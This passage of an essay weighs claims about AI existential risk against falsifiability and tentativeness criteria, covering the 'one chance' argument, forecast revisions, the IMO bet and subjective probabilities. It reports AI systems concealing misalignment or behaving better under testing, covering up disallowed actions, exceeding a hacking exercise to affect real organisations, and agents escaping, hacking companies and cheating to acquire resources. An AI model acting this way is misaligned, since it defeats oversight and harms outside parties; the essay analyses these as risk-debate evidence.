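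The argument from limited ability is stronger because it doesn't depend on a model's goals. A system that can't carry out a takeover won't do so, however badly its training went. Researchers can measure abilities more easily than goals, though a model might conceal some of its abilities too. But this argument weakens as models improve, and it will eventually stop working.

Outside review helps, within limits. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. Examples missing from the public version of the report led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone who read only that version would have been too optimistic.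 When a company removes evidence, reviewers can at least say so, as METR did after its later investigation of AI research at Anthropic.

### Is there only one chance?

The rest of claim 5 is that humanity gets only one attempt. In another passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future into "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals, and "after", when it would succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their ideas only before the change, but the ideas have to work on the first try after it.

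Barnett and colleagues ask why the change should be so sharp. Cars, planes and electricity became safer because people used successive versions and fixed what went wrong. They expect AIs to pass through a middle stage like Microsoft's, when nobody could easily shut them down but they couldn't take over the world either. They also consider people using genetic engineering to make their descendants smarter. After many generations the enhanced humans could defeat everyone else, but people would have had plenty of time to notice problems and adjust. They add that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, saw problems and patched them.

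Yudkowsky and Soares answer that slow progress wouldn't help much. They argue that if you tried to enslave unfriendly dragons, it wouldn't matter how slowly they grew up, because the adult dragons would "look at each other and nod and then roast you". Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slower growth would make them safer. The objection is fair, though it also applies to superhuman humans, who don't exist either. Microsoft does exist, but it consists of people, who can refuse an order or call the police.

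The two sides disagree less than these examples suggest. If AI keeps improving, some system will be the first that could defeat humanity, and a mistake with that one would be final even if progress had been gradual. People could still learn a great deal beforehand, provided the systems just below that level have the same faults as those just above it and the faults are visible. Engineers can test a bridge with heavier and heavier lorries because steel responds the same way whether or not anyone is inspecting it, but a misaligned AI might behave better during tests.

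Whether a misaligned system would wait before acting depends on its chances of success. Suppose it has a 5 per cent chance if it acts now, and would be certain to succeed if it were still running in a few years. Companies replace their models often, so its chance of lasting that long may be only 2 per cent. If it cares only about what it achieves itself, it does better to act now, and people will see it fail 95 per cent of the time. If it expects later models to share its goal, waiting may be better. The theory therefore predicts failed attempts unless successive models share a goal, so believers who expect no such warnings should explain why the models would share one.

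Smaller failures have already happened. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards in Anthropic's general releases were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute published a report, Anthropic investigated, and the institute no longer enables internet access by default in such tests.

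This is the kind of learning that Barnett and colleagues describe, and a model that hid all its faults would not have behaved this way. But Lindsey also mentions that AI systems have tried to cover up disallowed actions. We should expect clumsy cover-ups if models are starting to conceal things and aren't yet good at it, but also if they are imitating people who have broken a rule, so the cover-ups are only modest evidence for the first explanation.

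Another weakness of patching is that developers can fix only the faults they notice. If a model has 90 visible faults and 10 hidden ones, and its developers fix every visible one, it will look perfect but still have 10 faults. Both sides of the debate over existential risk should therefore expect to see the improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-5.

A better test would treat each new generation of models as a small version of the final change. Researchers would choose safety methods using an older model, then apply them unaltered to a much more capable one. It would favour Barnett and colleagues if the methods usually worked the first time, even across large jumps in ability, and Yudkowsky and Soares if they often failed. The final change could still be different, because only then would a system have a real opportunity to take over.

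### Verdict on claim 5

In its extreme form, claim 5 fails the falsifiability criterion. If a misaligned system would match a safe one on every test people can run, including tests of its internal workings, no observation made in time could count against the claim. The opposite claim, that such a system is safe, fails for the same reason. Failing the criterion does not show that either claim is false.

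A more modest form of the claim is falsifiable. It holds that misaligned systems usually hide their misalignment imperfectly, that hidden goals leave traces inside a model, and that concealment improves as models become more capable. If this is right, auditors with good tools should find hidden goals in some of the leading models. A long run of clean audits, using tools that reliably find goals planted by researchers, would be strong evidence against it. The tools aren't good enough yet, so a clean audit is weak evidence and the claim remains largely untested.

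The single-chance claim is partly true by definition, since some system has to be the first that could win against humanity. Its other part, that lessons from weaker systems won't carry over to stronger ones, could be false. Researchers can test this with each new generation of models if they set their methods and predictions before seeing the results.

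## Tentativeness: who has changed their mind, and over what

Overton's tentativeness criterion applies to people, so we have to look at how believers and sceptics responded to new evidence. Confidence alone doesn't violate the criterion. Ruse, for example, held his belief that he had a heart both tentatively and with extreme confidence. Unlike someone who refuses to revise, a confident person who is willing to do so says in advance what would change their mind, changes it when that happens, and doesn't reinterpret their old claims to fit the new facts. Someone who has never revised anything may have been right so far, so a lack of revisions counts against them only if the evidence contradicted their claims.

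### A date that moved in both directions

The AI Futures Project has published an unusually complete record of how its members' forecasts have changed. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described in detail how AI might take over its own development during 2027. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* later listed the forecasts that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who both co-wrote *AI 2027*, had made since 2018. Each date below is a median, meaning that the forecaster thought there was a 50 per cent chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive by then. The group takes AGI to mean AI that outdoes top human experts at virtually all tasks. Kokotajlo's first two dates are rough reconstructions from his answers to a similar question.

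| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | no record |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

They gave reasons for many of these changes. In 2022 Lifland wrote that he had badly underestimated progress on two tests of mathematics and general knowledge. In August 2025 Kokotajlo moved his date later after talking to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who had seen good arguments for very fast progress that year. Greenblatt (2025) explained in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that such progress might have meant AI that could complete eight-hour programming tasks about half the time by August. Progress was somewhat faster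 than before, but AI did not reach that level.

In 2026 the forecast dates moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, in the group's latest update, Lifland and colleagues all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their biggest reason was METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

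If a forecaster uses evidence well, nobody should be able to guess the direction of the next revision, because the forecaster would already have allowed for it. Lifland brought his date forward five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, which suggests he reacted too little to the evidence each time. He had deliberately discounted early dates because he thought people who worry about AI are biased towards them.

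Kokotajlo's record has a different weakness. His median was about four and a half years away in December 2022 and still nearly five years away in January 2026. *Consider chilling out in 2028* (Valentine, 2025) had compared talk of AI doom to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to keep rising but never gets any higher. Kokotajlo's dates fitted that pattern for three years, then broke it in 2026, when the predicted event came much closer. Valentine also suggested that people should seriously reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 felt basically like mid-2025. Valentine admitted that this condition is vague, but it was stated in advance.

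In January 2026 newspapers reported that the group had delayed its prediction. The group objected that it had never been confident of 2027, which was only the single most likely year, and that its medians were later because the forecasts left a good chance of much later dates. Kokotajlo had publicly given 2028 as his median in February 2025, before *AI 2027* came out, which suggests that the group was not reinterpreting its old claims. The group concedes that it didn't report the medians very prominently.

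In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75 per cent. In August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said their main method had "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows how long a task AI must be able to complete before it can replace programmers. They added methods based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. In November they examined why their model had failed to predict METR's result, but reached no strong conclusion. Ruse hoped scientists would behave this way, though a group with many methods can also unintentionally favour the ones that suit its current opinion.

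### Who underestimated AI

Benjamin Todd, a writer who argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, reviewed 18 months of forecasts by himself and others in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events) and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less.

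| What they forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
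| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd had an interest in showing that the optimists about AI progress were right, but he also criticised his own forecasts. He had given only a 7 per cent chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027, and he identified two mistakes. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the recent faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between it and the older one. He also didn't appreciate that a rise from 2 to 4 per cent on a test can represent as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20.

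Although some forecasts were too low, most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* discusses forecasts for that year that were too high, and advises forecasters as a whole not to change their views much in response.

Todd found that company leaders were the main group that was too optimistic, though only slightly. Things they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Their record looks much worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), where only one of five settled forecasts came true. The misses include Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The anonymous ledger collects the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than average, and counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss.

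Leaders' forecasts at least tend to have dates. Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicts that events will have clearly falsified this by the middle of that year, and criticizes the lack of clarity about what probability the company gives it. Redwood's own forecast may have been too cautious, though. It expected AI to speed up research engineering perhaps twofold by early 2027, but Anthropic's staff already estimate the effect on their work at about twelvefold.

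### The bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

In 2021 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, tried to find a prediction that would test their different views of how AI would develop. They chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school pupils. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records that Christiano gave an 8 per cent chance that an AI would win a gold medal by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16 per cent.

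This is a contrastive test. A gold medal would favour Yudkowsky's judgment by 16 to 8, or 2 to 1. Failure to win one would favour Christiano's by only 92 to 84, or about 1.1 to 1. Christiano wrote that a gold would perhaps raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 per cent, and his probability of a "hard takeoff" (a very rapid rise to superhuman ability) from 30 to 50 per cent. He would change his mind somewhat less if the AI won gold but couldn't solve the hardest problems.

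In July 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI each solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold. A prediction market on the question resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result. It was the weaker kind of gold he had allowed for. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) explains that the unsolved problem was much harder than anything AI had solved before, and the other five were no harder than problems it could already solve. Yudkowsky deserves only a little credit for the better forecast, since he had also thought a gold fairly unlikely.

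The bet was a good example of tentativeness, but it had little to do with catastrophe. Christiano had also looked for something that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that Yudkowsky could make a surprising prediction, but he found no clean disagreement that would resolve "before the end of days". Yudkowsky answered in the comments that he had suggested several developments that seemed likelier on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends, or somebody spending $10 trillion to train a single model. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but noted that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world ended. A bet against fast growth before a catastrophe therefore resolves too late to help anybody decide whom to believe.

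### Four months of argument

The largest attempt to find out whether argument could change people's minds about existential risk ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes how 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects relevant to existential risk forecast threats that included AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The organisers rewarded them for persuasive arguments as well as accuracy.

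The median expert on AI gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's view. This is weak evidence that either side was stubborn, because participants heard new arguments but hardly any new facts about what will happen by 2100 can have emerged in four months.

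The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* later scored the forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known by then. Four concerned AI: its scores on three tests, and whether it would reach gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters had given the Olympiad result a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent, close to Christiano's forecast. On average, superforecasters had given the four AI outcomes a probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent.

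The four outcomes favour the experts on the speed of AI, but by much less than the ratio of about 65 to 1 that comes from multiplying the probabilities each group gave them. That calculation assumes the outcomes were independent, and AI's unexpectedly fast progress affected all four. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because both were too optimistic about green technology. Neither group's individual forecasters beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

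The institute had hoped to use accuracy on near-term events to judge whose long-term estimates to trust, but it found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of existential risk. So neither the superforecasters, who gave low estimates, nor the experts, who gave higher ones, can cite a better record as support. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability of that at 1 per cent and experts at 9 per cent.

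### Did Yudkowsky and Soares fit old claims to new evidence?

Barnett and colleagues accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of always deciding, when evidence seems to go against them, that their theory was compatible with it all along. Whether the two reinterpret their past claims or the claims were always vague, Barnett and colleagues say, the theory "only ever explains data after the fact". We can check this on several points, using what people wrote at the time.

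Language models turned out to understand human values quite well. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that understanding a value isn't the same as pursuing it. Bostrom drew much the same distinction in 2012, so the reply wasn't invented to explain away language models. But if their theory never predicted that machines would fail to understand human values, the fact that language models do understand them doesn't support the theory.

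The charge is fairer when applied to the friendliness of chatbots. Yudkowsky and Soares apparently did not foresee that companies would build friendly chatbots, and their 2025 reasons for discounting that friendliness came after companies had done so. Those reasons may be right, but a theory that explains a success only afterwards should lose some credibility relative to one that predicted it.

The Olympiad bet is a clear counterexample to the claim that they never predict anything in advance, though it only concerned AI's abilities.

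Both sides can find support in the events of 2026. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, a review of the year since the book appeared, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) write that AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May, soon reached the internet, and began hacking other companies in July. They add that groups of agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. Omohundro had predicted in 2008 that advanced AI would seek resources, so believers in instrumental convergence can fairly claim some credit, although the agents may have been doing whatever their training had rewarded.

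But the same events count against the extreme form of claim 5, in which misaligned systems behave perfectly until nobody can stop them, because these agents misbehaved while people could still shut them down. Anyone who treats concealment and open misbehaviour as equally good confirmation is doing what Barnett and colleagues describe. To avoid this, believers need to say beforehand how often they expect to see each.

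### Sceptics and the limits that AI passed

Many sceptics predicted limits to what AI could do, and AI has passed several of them. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, forecast rapid progress in mathematics. According to Todd, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems.

Marcus (2026) now argues against the fear that AI will wipe out humanity within a few years. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, he accepts that AI is already causing harm and poses many real risks, but dismisses "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies". Because of his mistake about mathematics, his calling something a fantasy is not much evidence against it. But the mistake doesn't show that he is wrong about extinction, because an AI would need far more than mathematical ability to cause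 it.

Robert de Neufville handled a similar mistake well. In 2025 he wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, and he suspected they were the wrong tool because they rarely produced insights near the frontier of knowledge. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, says this is clearly no longer true, now that they solve important open problems in mathematics, and that AI forecasters are close to human performance. He still thinks his earlier statement was probably right at the time, but he doesn't pretend it meant something else. He now works with a company that makes AI forecasters, which gives him a reason to favor his new view.

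Some sceptics who follow the physicist David Deutsch think language models only remix their training data and can't create new explanations the way Darwin and Einstein did. They could respond to recent proofs by AI by saying that a proof isn't an explanation. That would be reasonable if they had made this distinction before AI began proving things. Otherwise they would be changing their claim to fit the results. They could make the claim testable by naming a discovery that would count as a new explanation.

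High test scores don't refute every sceptic either. Epoch AI points out that two people can expect the same scores and still disagree about when AI will match humans, because one of them thinks the tests matter less. It describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, Barnett's company. Sceptics can consistently argue that a test means little if they say so before the results arrive, rather than using it as an excuse afterwards.

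### The date or the danger?

Most of the believers' revisions concern when powerful AI will arrive. Each time AI Futures Project changed its dates, it still held that superintelligence will eventually exist and might come soon. In November, Lifland and colleagues still wrote that companies were not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher.

Soares has changed even less. He already considered catastrophe by 2070 more likely than not when he commented on Carlsmith's report. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that Soares now thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left. He has also stopped saving for retirement, which shows that he is sincere but not that he is willing to revise his view.

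People had a good reason to change their predicted dates for superintelligence while mostly keeping their estimates of the risk. The risk is roughly the probability that superintelligence arrives multiplied by the probability that it causes catastrophe if it does. Someone who was already 95 per cent sure it would arrive this century can't raise that probability much after a year of fast progress, so they change only the date. But someone who gave it a 20 per cent chance of arriving, and a 2 per cent chance of causing catastrophe if it did, put the total risk at 0.4 per cent. If the surprises of 2025 and 2026 raise the first probability to 80 per cent, the total should rise to 1.6 per cent. Fast progress should therefore change the risk estimates of many sceptics more than those of believers.

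The second number, the probability of catastrophe if superintelligence arrives, should change with the results of training experiments and the behavior of real systems. That evidence is mixed, because researchers have found unintended goals and have also made models behave better. Believers who treat these results as relevant should be able to say which raised their estimate and which lowered it. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate, but he did so in May 2022, before most of the experiments.

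Experts still don't agree with Soares. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that they put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3 per cent by 2030 and 2 per cent by 2050. Comparing these figures with the 2022 tournament's can't show whether experts have changed their minds, because the questions were different.

### Verdict by group

The AI Futures Project meets the tentativeness criterion for its dates. It published forecasts, graded them, and revised them both earlier and later. Its next test is whether a superhuman AI researcher exists by the end of 2027. The only exception it allowed, a substantial deliberate slowdown, should be easy to observe. It has not shown the same openness to changing its mind about the danger itself.

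Yudkowsky meets the criterion on AI's abilities, where he made a forecast that could have failed. He and Soares meet it only weakly on the central claim of their book. They would meet it more fully if they named a result from the next generation of models that would lower their estimate, and said by how much.

Christiano met the tentativeness criterion on the Olympiad, and even wrote out three years in advance how he would revise his views. The superforecasters and experts in the tournament gave exact probabilities, so they are easy to hold to account. The superforecasters have more to revise than the experts because AI progress surprised them more.

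When company leaders predict that something will happen by a certain date, the date is usually somewhat too early. One test of their tentativeness is whether they admit the mistake when the date passes. If Redwood is right, Anthropic will face this test by the middle of 2027.

Sceptics differ too much to be judged as a group. De Neufville meets the tentativeness criterion, and Mechanize's view of benchmarks is compatible with high scores without any reinterpretation. People who call a forecast a fantasy without saying what would change their minds do not meet the criterion, even if the forecast turns out to be wrong.

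## Probabilities for an event that has never happened

Claim 6, that catastrophe is probable, fits Overton's criteria worst. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10 per cent. That forecast allows for both a catastrophe and a safe century, so neither outcome would contradict it. The same is true of a forecast of 1 per cent or 60 per cent. A single outcome can strictly falsify only a forecast of 0 or 100 per cent, and few people defend those.

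### What Popper did about probabilities

Popper knew that probabilities were a problem for falsifiability. A coin that lands heads half the time could still land heads a thousand times in a row, although this is extremely improbable. He conceded that a probability therefore can't be falsified in the strict logical sense. This seemed to threaten his whole account of science, since physicists use probabilities constantly and know when to reject one.

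His answer was that scientists adopt a rule. They treat extremely improbable results as if the hypothesis ruled them out, and they reject the hypothesis if they can produce such results repeatedly. A physicist who once saw all the gas in a small container gather at one end might suspect a mistake, but if she could make it happen whenever she liked, she would stop believing that the molecules move at random.

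This rule works for coins and gases because people can repeat the experiment. Popper later argued that even an event that happens only once can have a real probability. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he thought of probabilities as propensities, or tendencies of a situation to produce certain results. The chance of rain on a particular August day would then be a fact about the weather that day. If he was right, there may be a true probability of AI catastrophe whatever anyone believes. But people measure a propensity from repeated results, so even if "10 per cent" has a meaning under his theory, nobody has a way to check it.

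### Testing the forecaster instead

Forecasters partly avoid this problem by testing many of a person's predictions together rather than one at a time. If someone gives a 10 per cent chance to each of 100 unrelated events, about 10 should happen. If those forecasts were right, the probability of 30 or more happening would be about 1 in 40 million. So if 30 do happen, we can apply Popper's rule and say that this person's "10 per cent" is too low.

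Scoring rules express this as a number. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 10 per cent scores 0.01 if nothing happens and 0.81 if the event happens. For events that happen 10 per cent of the time, that forecast scores 0.090 on average and a forecast of 1 per cent scores 0.098, so over many events the more accurate forecaster gets the better score.

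When forecasts are scored on a single event, the less accurate forecaster will often get the better score. If the true chance of the event is 10 per cent, then nine times out of ten someone who says 1 per cent will score better than someone who says 10 per cent.

### What quiet years show

People can also divide a long forecast into yearly ones, which gives them more outcomes to check. If the risk is 1 per cent a year, the arithmetic is the same as for the lights over the lake. Ten years without a catastrophe have a probability of 0.99^10, or about 0.90, so they favour the view that there is no risk by only 1.1 to 1. Someone who began undecided between the two views should still give the 1 per cent risk a 47 per cent chance of being right. It would take about 298 years without a catastrophe to reach 20 to 1.

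Higher estimates are easier to test. Five years without a catastrophe are 32 times as likely if there is no risk as they are if the risk is 50 per cent a year. But hardly anyone thinks the risk is the same every year. Most believers think it was close to zero while AI was weak and rises as AI improves, so they can fairly say that the years so far count for little. Their view could be tested in the years when some system could defeat humanity if it tried, but they would first have to say how anyone would know that those years had begun.

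### Nobody scores a forecast after extinction

If 1,000 planets like ours each had a true extinction risk of 10 per cent, everyone would die on about 100 of them. If one forecaster on each planet put the risk at 10 per cent and another put it at 0.1 per cent, the second would have the better score on all of the roughly 900 surviving planets, even though the 0.1 per cent estimate is a hundred times too low.

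Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that a similar effect distorts estimates of natural risks such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions. People estimate these risks from how often such disasters happened in the past. But they can't find a disaster in their own past that would have prevented them from existing, so their estimates will be systematically too low.

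Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, reconstructs the main example used to argue for an anthropic shadow. Each period of history has a 50 per cent chance of an eruption, and life survives an eruption only one time in ten. Half of all periods are therefore quiet, 5 per cent have an eruption that life survives, and 45 per cent end in extinction. Survivors looking back will find eruptions in about 5 of every 55 periods, or 1 in 11, when the true rate is 5.5 times as high.

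Thomas accepts this arithmetic but thinks it leaves out how unlikely such survivors are. Suppose geologists find one eruption in 11 periods and want to know whether the true rate is 1 in 2 or 1 in 11. Life is about 280 times as likely to last that long at the lower rate. Given that it did last, finding just one eruption is about 4 times as likely at the higher rate. Combined, these two facts favour the lower rate by about 72 to 1. The geologists would get the same result if eruptions never killed anyone, so they can use the record without correcting for survival.

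He also imagines an observer on Mars, who would exist whatever happened on Earth. She reads the same geological record and reasons about it in the ordinary way. A person on Earth has the same evidence about eruptions, so it is hard to see why they should reach a different conclusion. Some philosophers would dispute this, because they disagree about what people may infer from their own existence.

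If Thomas is right, survival is evidence of low risk, but a short period of survival is very weak evidence. On each of the 900 surviving planets, survival favours the 0.1 per cent forecast over the 10 per cent forecast by 0.999 to 0.9, or about 1.1 to 1. The inhabitants would be wrong to treat the low forecaster's better score as proof that the forecast was right. We would make the same mistake if we concluded from a few safe years with capable AI that the sceptics were right.

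### Do the numbers have any basis?

Nobody can check a forecast of extinction against outcomes, so the forecaster needs another way to justify it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that no forecaster has one. They say that if they announced an 80 per cent chance of aliens landing within ten years, we would ask for their evidence, and that we should do the same with forecasts about AI.

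Most risk estimates are based on similar cases. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. For human extinction from AI, people have suggested comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't use any of these to estimate how likely people are to build superintelligence or lose control of it.

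People can also derive a probability from a model, as Ruse's scientist derived the path of the baseball. Sherlock Holmes once put his chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds, because he had worked out that the man was searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. Nobody understands AI development this well. Some researchers have tried to predict how much computation human-level AI will need by assuming that it needs about as much as a brain, but even that assumption is doubtful, and it does not address the chance of losing control of AI.

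The remaining basis for a probability is personal judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor call such estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, the estimate of an AI expert at the high end of the experts' range was at least 100 times that of a superforecaster at the low end of the superforecasters' range.

A forecaster's good record may not be a reason to trust their estimate of extinction risk. Someone who is good at predicting elections may not be good at predicting extinction, and we can learn almost nothing from a record about how well someone estimates very small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the exact probability of everything, except that one of them never gives a figure below 1 per cent. They disagree only about rare events, and never by more than one percentage point. To find out from their records which is better, we would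 need around a trillion forecasts using the Brier score, or about a hundred million using the logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily.

This is a very good argument against using forecasters' track records to choose between 1 per cent and one in a million. It is less relevant to a dispute between 10 per cent and 1 per cent, because if someone regularly gave 10 per cent to things that happen 1 per cent of the time, a hundred forecasts would usually be enough to reveal the error. Nobody knows, however, whether skill at forecasting ordinary events carries over to forecasting extinction.

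### Replies in defence of subjective probability

Many people who use probabilities for unique events think of them as degrees of belief, which don't require a series of similar events. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly accept this, but say they object to the evidence for these particular numbers and to their use in policy.

Defenders reply that the evidence is always imperfect. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it. The engineers had no large statistical trials either. Risk management often has to rely on imprecise and disputed expert judgments, because doing nothing is also a choice. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studied superforecasters, similarly argues that even events that look unique can be compared with others. When people were forecasting whether Greece would leave the euro,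 no country had ever done so, but forecasters could look at failed negotiations or withdrawals from other international agreements. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that extinction from AI is much less like anything in the past than a Greek exit was. They are right, but that is a reason to treat the number as uncertain rather than to give no number.

Degrees of belief must also be consistent with one another. Someone who gives a 50 per cent chance that a certain kind of AI will exist, and a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe if it does, can't put the total chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent, because this route alone contributes 20 per cent. We can find such mistakes without waiting for an outcome.

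One reader commented under the essay that the uncertainty applies to both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor are confident that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and they have no set of similar cases for that estimate either. Another reader raised a problem for both sides. A forecast of asteroid impacts can leave out what people might do to stop them, but AI exists only because people develop it, and companies try to make their systems controllable because customers want that. So it isn't obvious how large the risk would be if nobody did anything about it. Two people who both say 10 per cent may differ on whether they are assuming a serious effort at safety, and a warning that makes people careful will look like a false alarm.

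Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a number has no authority by itself, and that we learn little from a survey that reports only an average. But they also wrote that little evidence could change anyone's mind about the risk in either direction. That was more plausible in 2024 than it is now, after experiments on reward-seeking and measurements of how fast AI is improving. People now have evidence about several of the steps that lead to claim 6, but they still have no agreed way to combine it into an overall probability.

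### Can anyone predict what people will discover?

Popper had a more general reason to distrust predictions about the future of humanity. The course of history depends heavily on what people come to know, and nobody can know now what people will first discover later, because knowing it would already be the discovery. He concluded that nobody can scientifically predict the course of history. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also argued that human history as a whole happens only once, so people can't test a supposed law about it the way they test a law of gravity.

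David Deutsch applies this argument to probabilities, and uses "prophecy" to mean claiming to know what nobody can yet know. In his example, people in 1900 couldn't have given nuclear power or the internet even a low probability, because they hadn't thought of them. A forecast of AI catastrophe likewise depends on future discoveries about how to build and control AI.

The argument shows that people can't predict the content of a discovery, but they can sometimes predict that one will come. Someone who expected AI to solve a famous mathematical problem didn't need to know the solution. Forecasts of this kind can still be very wrong, as Deutsch would expect, and most AI researchers expected that achievement decades later than it happened.

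Deutsch's argument also counts against anyone who is confident that we will be safe. Anyone who says that researchers will learn to control superintelligence in time is predicting knowledge that nobody has yet. Deutsch believes that people can solve any problem that the laws of nature allow them to solve, but even if he is right, they might not solve this one soon enough. The argument is a good reason for both sides to avoid extreme probabilities, but it doesn't show which side is closer to the truth.

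### How scientists estimate other rare disasters

Scientists can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact destroying a civilisation, even though nobody has seen it happen. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know roughly how frequency falls as energy rises. If impacts with ten times the energy are consistently five times as rare, impacts with a thousand times the energy should be 125 times as rare, even if nobody has observed one. Scientists also use data from nuclear weapons tests to calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide.

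Estimating the risk of nuclear war is harder. Physicists know a lot about what the weapons do, but whether anyone uses them depends on human decisions. Historians can count close calls such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. If such a crisis happens once every 50 years, and each has a 10 per cent chance of turning into a nuclear war, the yearly risk is 0.2 per cent. The historical record partly supports the first number, but the second is mostly a judgment.

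For particle colliders, scientists rely on a known mechanism. Besides the black hole that Dubhashi mentioned, some people feared that a collider would create a clump of "strange matter" that would convert the earth into more of itself. Physicists answered that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years, many at much higher energies, and that the moon and stars have survived. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, a 2017 study of how courts should treat such dangers, notes that physicists had not published any odds of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, though one of them spoke of less than 1 in 10^40.

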